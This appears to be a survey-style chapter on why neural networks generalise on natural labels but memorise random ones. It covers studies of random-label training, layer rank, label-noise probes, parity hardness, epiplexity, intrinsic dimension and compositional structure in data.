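A network trained on random labels still learns something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They then scaled its weights back to their original size, because larger weights alone can speed up training, and trained it further on 25,000 different images. In some settings it fitted the new images faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random.

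They trace the benefit to the principal components of the images, the directions in which small patches of pixels vary most. For Gaussian inputs, they prove that training on random labels gives the first layer's weights the same principal components as the inputs. The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the random starting weights have a preferred direction, so any preferred directions in the trained weights must come from the inputs.

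To check that this accounts for the faster training, they drew new first-layer filters at random with the same covariance as the trained ones. A small convolutional network that started from these filters gained almost all of the benefit. They then calculated starting weights for three layers from the images alone, without training on random labels. After 100 training steps on real labels, test accuracy was 40 per cent, compared with 31 per cent from an ordinary start. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56 and 53 per cent.

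Training on random labels first can also harm later learning. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the VGG network learned the new images more slowly than one trained from scratch. Many units in its later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding when the data changed. This effect was weaker in wider networks. Even in the setting where the pretrained network learned faster, its final test accuracy on real labels was lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

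Maennel and colleagues observed the same alignment of the first layer with the inputs when they trained on real labels. A network can therefore learn useful features of images while memorising their labels, and the alignment alone can't explain why networks generalise on real labels but not on random ones.

### Rank and alignment of the layers

The inner layers do differ. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained three types of network on true and random labels and tracked the singular values $\sigma_i$ of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input along different directions. The effective rank summarises how evenly they are spread:

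$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

It is low if a few directions dominate and highest if all the singular values are equal.

In a fully connected network that fitted both sets of labels perfectly, the inner layers had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels. With true labels, the strongest output directions of one layer also came to match the directions the next layer amplified most. With random labels, this alignment appeared early and then faded. A VGG network and an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, showed similar but weaker results, although the LSTM did not fit the random labels completely.

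Yunis suggests that the low rank reflects structure shared by the images in each class, which would make it a consequence of learnable labels. Yunis also notes that existing theory does not use the alignment between layers.

*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests the role of rank more directly by penalising the sum of the singular values, which favours low-rank weights. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared singular values. The experiments randomised 10 to 60 per cent of the training labels. On MNIST, the advantage over ordinary weight decay grew with the share of randomised labels, reaching 17.78 percentage points at 60 per cent, and the networks memorised fewer wrong labels. For BERT, a pretrained language model, the largest gain was 4.59 points.

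This is evidence that memorising wrong labels is harder with low-rank weights. But Yunis found that inner layers trained on true labels become low-rank even without weight decay.

### Generalisation that survives memorisation

A network that has memorised wrong labels may contain more useful information than its predictions reflect. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained several types of network with 20 to 80 per cent of labels corrupted. They classified test images with simple probes, which use one layer's outputs instead of the network's predictions. One probe finds the main direction of a layer's outputs for each class in the corrupted training set, and assigns a new image to the class whose direction is closest.

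The networks' test accuracy rose early, peaked and then fell as they memorised the wrong labels. Probe accuracy on the best layers usually rose with it, then fell less and levelled off higher. For most networks, replacing the last layer's weights with the probe's class directions immediately improved test accuracy, without further training or clean labels. The main exception was ResNet-18, where the edit lowered accuracy, especially at lower levels of label corruption.

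The probes can work because the wrong labels are spread over many classes. With ten classes and 80 per cent corruption, 28 per cent of the images labelled "cat" are cats, while each other class makes up 8 per cent. A direction calculated from all the images labelled "cat" can therefore still point towards cats. An ordinary linear probe, trained to fit the corrupted labels, usually did worse, perhaps because it learned the errors too.

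Part of this hidden accuracy doesn't come from training. The probes scored well above chance on networks with untrained random weights. In some early layers of ResNet-18 at high corruption, a probe on the untrained network even beat the best accuracy the network itself reached during training. We therefore have to compare probes on trained and untrained networks before attributing what the probes find to training.

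Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared network layers using a method that does not require labels. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour in one network's layer and checked how near that neighbour was in another network's layer. If near neighbours stay near, the first layer predicts which images are close in the second. They applied this method to fully connected networks trained on 4,000 MNIST images and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

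In very wide networks, moderate label noise hardly changed the information in the hidden layers. The final class scores changed considerably, and differed even between networks trained on the same noisy labels. Much of the damage from wrong labels therefore seems to occur in the last layer, which fits the success of editing only that layer's weights.

However, Umar and colleagues also found that in very wide networks, hidden layers trained on correct labels and hidden layers with random weights predicted each other well. The hidden layers may therefore resist label noise partly because training changes them so little, as in the fixed-kernel regime.

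Layers trained on fully random labels contained less information than random features and gave a higher test error. This need not contradict the benefit that Maennel and colleagues found, because they measured how fast a network could be trained further, not how well its existing layers represented the images.

### Cause and consequence

Like training time in the randomisation experiments, these internal quantities may differ between natural and random labels without causing generalisation. Low rank and similar gradients could both arise because photographs of cats have something in common and share a label. Most of these observations also have no theorem connecting them to test error.

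Interventions can rule out some of these doubts, but the interventions above mainly show how to stop a network from memorising noise, and networks generalise from natural labels without such measures. A more relevant test would keep the natural labels and the perfect fit, weaken the proposed cause, and measure whether test error rises. Mingard and colleagues came close to this test when they weakened the bias towards simple functions. A comparable test for rank would have to make the inner layers high-rank without making the labels harder to learn.

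## What makes natural data learnable

Similar gradients, low-rank layers and compressible weights occur when networks learn natural labels and largely disappear when the labels are random. An explanation based on any of these properties must therefore also include a claim about how natural labels relate to the images. A theorem about averages over all possible labellings shows that such a claim is necessary.

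### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible two-class labellings, every learning method classifies exactly half of the examples it has not seen correctly. Among the labellings that agree with the training labels, a new image is a cat in half and a dog in the other half, so any prediction is right for half of them. A method that beats chance on some labellings must therefore do worse than chance on others.

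A proof that networks generalise on natural labels therefore has to use a property that natural labels have and most labellings lack. As already discussed, natural labels align with the kernel of a wide network, networks with random weights produce them unusually often, and a fairly small teacher network may be able to predict them. But these properties describe how well the labels suit a particular kind of model, and don't explain what makes photographs of cats suit neural networks.

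One proposal is that natural labels have short descriptions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used convolutional networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The total number of bits for the network, the corrections to its mistakes and the decompression program was much smaller than random labels would need. They also fed tabular data, such as airline delays, into image networks, with one column per pixel. Compression bounds accounted for most of these networks' accuracy, although the tables had no spatial structure. This suggests that datasets from unrelated fields share some structure, and counts against the view that the bias of neural networks suits photographs but not tables.

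### Simple rules that networks fail to learn

But a short description is not enough. In a parity problem, the input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Writing down the rule takes only $d$ bits. Two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so for $d = 30$ the chance that at least one wrong rule fits 40 random examples is less than one in a thousand. Each example gives one linear equation, so standard algebra can find the right rule quickly.

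Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer of $10d$ units on this problem. Some setting of the weights computes each parity rule exactly, yet by about $d = 30$ training made no progress beyond guessing in a reasonable time. Their theorem explains why. Let $F_h(w)$ be the expected loss of a network with weights $w$ when the hidden rule is $h$. Averaged over all $2^d$ rules,

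$$\mathbb{E}_h\big\|\nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(w)\big\|^2 \le \frac{G(w)^2}{2^d}$$

where $G(w)^2$ limits the average squared gradient of the network's output. The left side measures how much the gradient depends on which rule is the right one. Different parity rules are uncorrelated, so no gradient can be strongly related to many of them at once, and the available signal is spread over all $2^d$ rules. For $d = 30$, the average signal is less than a billionth of $G(w)^2$. This holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help.

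Parities are hard for gradient training as people normally use it, but not for every form of it. The difficulty comes from not knowing the subset, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable network can learn the parity of all the bits. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the theorem does not prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail, because the right algorithm can still learn the rule from gradients on individual examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently, with small batches and carefully designed starting weights that don't depend on the hidden subset.

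Pseudorandom functions are even harder to learn. Such a function uses a short secret key to label every input, and nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish its labels from random ones. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 how to build these functions from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If one-way functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume, no efficient algorithm can learn every rule that a small circuit can compute.

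Even the random labels in an experiment may have a short description. JAX, a library for training neural networks, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. If researchers used it to draw labels for the CIFAR-10 images, the seed and a short program would reproduce all 50,000 labels, but a network would still have to memorise them. The property that makes natural labels learnable must therefore depend on what a learner with limited computation can find.

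Whatever makes natural data learnable also has to involve the images and labels together. According to "Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning", Ohad Shamir gave evidence that neither well-behaved inputs nor a well-behaved labelling rule is enough by itself to ensure that gradient methods succeed.

### Information for learners with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information in a way that takes computation into account. For labels $Y$ and images $X$, they consider all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$ and give a probability for each possible labelling. The best program is

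$$P^* = \arg\min_P \Big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(Y \mid X)\big] \Big\}$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to record the actual labels with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is called the epiplexity of the labels, and the second is called their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures learnable structure, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable.

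For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, the best program just guesses, so epiplexity is close to zero and entropy is about 166,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator with an unknown seed has almost the same epiplexity and entropy as random data when measured with efficient programs, although the seed may be short. For natural labels, a program that recognises cats and ships is longer, but it shortens the encoding of the labels by more than the length it adds. Labels that are all "cat" also have almost no epiplexity, so entropy is the quantity that separates natural labels from random ones.

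An experiment with cellular automata shows that the length of a rule's description is a poor guide to how easily a network can learn it. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, all the cells update by the same rule, which sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any such rule. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models learned one rule almost immediately, made slow but continued progress on a second, and made no progress on a third.

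The definition still leaves a gap because it limits how long the finished program can run, but not how long it takes to find. For a particular parity rule, a program that contains the hidden subset is short and fast, so both epiplexity and entropy are low, yet ordinary gradient training fails to learn the rule. Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that the definition could instead allow only models that a given training procedure can reach. That version would match the puzzle more closely, but it would also be harder to calculate without training.

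Their practical estimates do rely on training. The simpler one measures the loss on each new batch just before the network trains on it, then adds up how far these losses lie above the final loss. This uses labels that the network has not yet seen, so it measures generalisation instead of predicting it. Their estimates for images also concern a different task, predicting the pixels. Over 99 per cent of the information in CIFAR-5M, a large set of images similar to CIFAR-10, was random in this sense, but we can infer little from that about how easily a network can predict the labels.

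### Low intrinsic dimension

One property that researchers can measure directly is a dataset's intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe its inputs. For images, it may be far below the number of pixels, because most combinations of pixels don't look like a photograph of anything. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between images. In $m$ dimensions, doubling the radius around an image multiplies the number of neighbours within it by about $2^m$, so they could estimate $m$ from how quickly that number grows with the radius.

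The estimates depend on how many neighbours they used:

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension | Best test accuracy listed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 99.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11–23 | 93.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 99.37 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 88.55 |

To test whether dimension affects learning, Pope and colleagues generated pictures of two dog breeds, controlling the dimension through the number of free inputs to the image generator. A ResNet-18 needed more examples to reach a given test error when the dimension was higher. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across made little difference. When the task was to separate pairs of classes from real datasets, those with higher estimated dimension mostly needed more examples too, but there were exceptions, and they conclude that other features of the data also matter. An example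 in the table is CIFAR-100, whose estimated dimension is slightly lower than CIFAR-10's but whose classes are harder to tell apart.

In theory, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with dimension. If a learner needed one example for every combination of high and low values of the variables, it would need 8,192 examples for 13 variables but about 67 million for 26, far more than the 50,000 training examples in CIFAR-10. The dimension estimates are therefore neither low enough nor precise enough to explain the observed error.

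A more basic problem is that intrinsic dimension depends only on the images, so randomising the labels doesn't change it. It may help to explain why photographs are easier to learn from than other inputs, but it can't explain why networks generalise on natural labels and memorise random ones.

Related quantities that involve the labels do distinguish natural labels from noisy or random ones. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes earlier measurements in which the dimension of the features in a network's final layer fell throughout training on natural labels. With noisy labels, it fell at first, then rose as the network overfitted. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of adjustable values with which a network can still be trained nearly as well as usual. A fully connected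 network needed 750 for MNIST with natural labels and 190,000 to memorise random ones. Both measurements require training the network first, so neither predicts the difference from the data alone.

### Labels that agree between neighbours

Another candidate property is that similar images usually have the same label. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2021), in *The Randomness of Input Data Spaces is an A Priori Predictor*, measured this with a random walk through the training set:

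1. Start at a random image and write down its label.
2. Move to one of its ten nearest neighbours, chosen at random, and write down that label.
3. Continue for a million steps.
4. Apply Maurer's universal test, a statistical test for random number generators, to the resulting list of labels.

If neighbouring images tend to share a label, the list of labels contains long runs of the same label and the test detects a pattern, whereas random labels give a random list. Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to similarity, so another network first compressed the images into fewer numbers without using their labels.

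Networks were trained to fit the training set perfectly on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a growing share of the labels randomised. The correlation between the walk's score for structure and the test error was stronger than −0.97. But any measure that detects label noise would correlate strongly with test error here, because adding noise raises the error and also makes the list more random.

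A second experiment is more informative because it kept the natural labels and scrambled the images in four ways. The correlation was stronger than −0.99, but it covered only a few conditions. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way lowered the score more for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, where individual pixels are informative without their neighbours.

Briesch and colleagues also compared easy and hard photographs of cats and dogs, chosen by how well other networks classified them. The easy ones had a more orderly list of labels and a much lower test error. But a cat that networks mistake for a dog probably has dogs among its neighbours, so the selection itself may have produced much of the difference.

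The walk can detect patterns other than agreement between neighbouring labels. If each step changes one bit and the label is the parity of all the bits, the labels alternate. If the label is instead the parity of a hidden set of 15 out of 30 bits, each step changes it with probability one half, and the list of labels looks like coin flips. The test would then correctly suggest that a network will have difficulty learning the rule, even though the rule is simple.

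The method works only for two classes, and no theorem connects its score to test error. For very wide networks, there is such a theorem for a similar property, the label's alignment with the kernel. But agreement between neighbours can't fully explain why deep networks do so well. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* that kernel methods can already exploit both low dimension and smoothly varying labels, yet deep networks do considerably better on many datasets.

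### Hierarchical composition

Cagnetta and colleagues propose that deep networks exploit the hierarchical structure of data. A picture of an animal contains a face and a body, a face contains eyes and a mouth, and these consist of edges. Their random hierarchy model is an artificial classification task with this kind of structure. Each of $n_c$ classes can produce $m$ different strings of $s$ high-level features. Each feature can produce $m$ different strings of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels. The rules are random, except that no string can come from two features. The network receives only the lowest level, which has $s^L$ features, and must predict the class.

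With $n_c = m = 8$, $s = 2$, $L = 3$ and eight possible features at each level, there are about 16.8 million different inputs. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to this total. Networks with more layers than the hierarchy needed only about

$$P^* = n_c\, m^L$$

examples, or 4,096 in this case. The advantage depended on learning features, since deep networks in the fixed-kernel regime did not have it.

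The formula comes from comparing a signal with noise. Strings that stand for the same feature are synonyms, and swapping them never changes the class. A network can recognise synonyms because they occur equally often with each class:

- The random rules make a given string more common in some classes than in others. With $v$ possible features per level, the relative difference is about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$.
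- In a training set of $P$ examples, about $P/(n_c m v)$ belong to a given class and have a given string in a given position. Chance therefore changes the observed frequency by a relative amount of about $\sqrt{n_c m v/P}$.

The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, where both are about 35 per cent in the example above. With more data, the signal stands out and the network can treat synonyms alike, which simplifies the task at the next level. The proof covers only a two-layer network with one string as input, trained for a single gradient step, but the formula matched experiments with deep networks.

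Cagnetta and colleagues then changed the rules so that every string was equally common in every class, and no single string gave any information about the class. The labels still followed a hierarchy of short rules. Parity is the simplest task of this kind. Deep networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs, particularly when there were more than two features per level. Because the change removed the correlations between strings and classes but kept the hierarchy, the result is unusually direct evidence that those correlations help networks generalise. It shows that a network can fail to generalise on labels that follow a rule, much as it does on random labels, if no small part of the input is related to the label.

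For CIFAR-10, they take three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms as reasonable values. The formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured these values for photographs, and the result is sensitive to them. With four levels, the range would be about 6,000 to 500,000. Test error in the model also drops sharply around $P^*$, whereas on real data such as MNIST it falls gradually as the training set grows.

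### Compositional sparsity

A broader version of the same idea drops the fixed hierarchy. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, call a function of $d$ variables compositionally sparse if we can build it from functions that each depend on only a few variables. The number of these functions must grow no faster than a fixed power of $d$.

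Deep networks can represent such functions with far fewer weights than shallow ones. To approximate a function of $d$ variables to within $\epsilon$, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of $\epsilon^{-d}$ weights, while a deep network that follows the function's structure needs about $d\,\epsilon^{-2}$. For eight variables and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 100 million weights compared with 800, ignoring constant factors.

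Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, argues that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. Any computation that finishes in a reasonable number of steps can be written as a circuit of simple gates with at most three inputs each, and a small piece of network can approximate each gate. If people and machines can label photographs efficiently, then the labelling rule is also compositionally sparse.

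Compositional sparsity is too general to explain learning on its own, because parities and pseudorandom functions are also efficiently computable and therefore compositionally sparse. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the property is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning. We also cannot check for it on a single dataset, because the definition concerns how the number of parts grows with $d$.

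Narrower classes of functions are more promising. In a staircase function, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ with each variable equal to +1 or −1, each term after the first multiplies the previous one by a new variable. Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors proved in 2021 that a form of layer-by-layer gradient descent can learn such functions efficiently. The last term alone is a parity, which is hard to find when it involves many variables, but the earlier terms allow the algorithm to identify those variables one at a time. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) likewise proves that, for some distributions, a gradient-based algorithm learns functions that shallow networks can't express efficiently. In both cases, as in the random hierarchy model, learning succeeds when simple parts of the rule are related to the label.

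Danhofer and colleagues say it is still an open question which compositional structures networks can discover from data, and whether stochastic gradient descent can discover them without further help. They cite bounds that become much tighter when each unit has few connections, as in convolutional networks. But a network has the same connections whether it is trained on natural or random labels, so sparse connections alone can't explain the difference in generalisation.

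### Towards a theory of natural data

The four candidates have different strengths, and none of them yet provides an informative bound for a realistic network.

| Property | Measurable before training | Differs for random labels | Predicts test error on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low intrinsic dimension | yes | no | roughly ranks some datasets |
| Agreement between neighbours | yes, for two classes | yes | follows the error as labels or images become more random |
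| Hierarchy with correlations | not yet for photographs | yes | plausible sample size for CIFAR-10, from assumed values |
| Compositional sparsity | no | not established | no |

Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the main open directions. They observe that models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics, and ask which statistics these are and whether they change between models or during training. They argue that we need a theory of deep learning as well, rather than a theory of data alone, because we must also describe how a network learns the structure in the data.

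Many datasets share regularities, such as power laws in the spectra of images and sounds and in the frequencies of words. But these are properties of the inputs, so images keep them when the labels are random. An explanation of why networks generalise on natural labels but memorise random ones would have to rely on correlations between parts of an image and its class, like those in the random hierarchy model.

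Simon and colleagues also propose the demanding test of predicting, before training any networks, how fast the loss falls with more data. A theory of natural data should be able to derive figures like Nagarajan and Kolter's exponent of −0.43 for MNIST from the images and labels. No existing framework can do this reliably in realistic settings.
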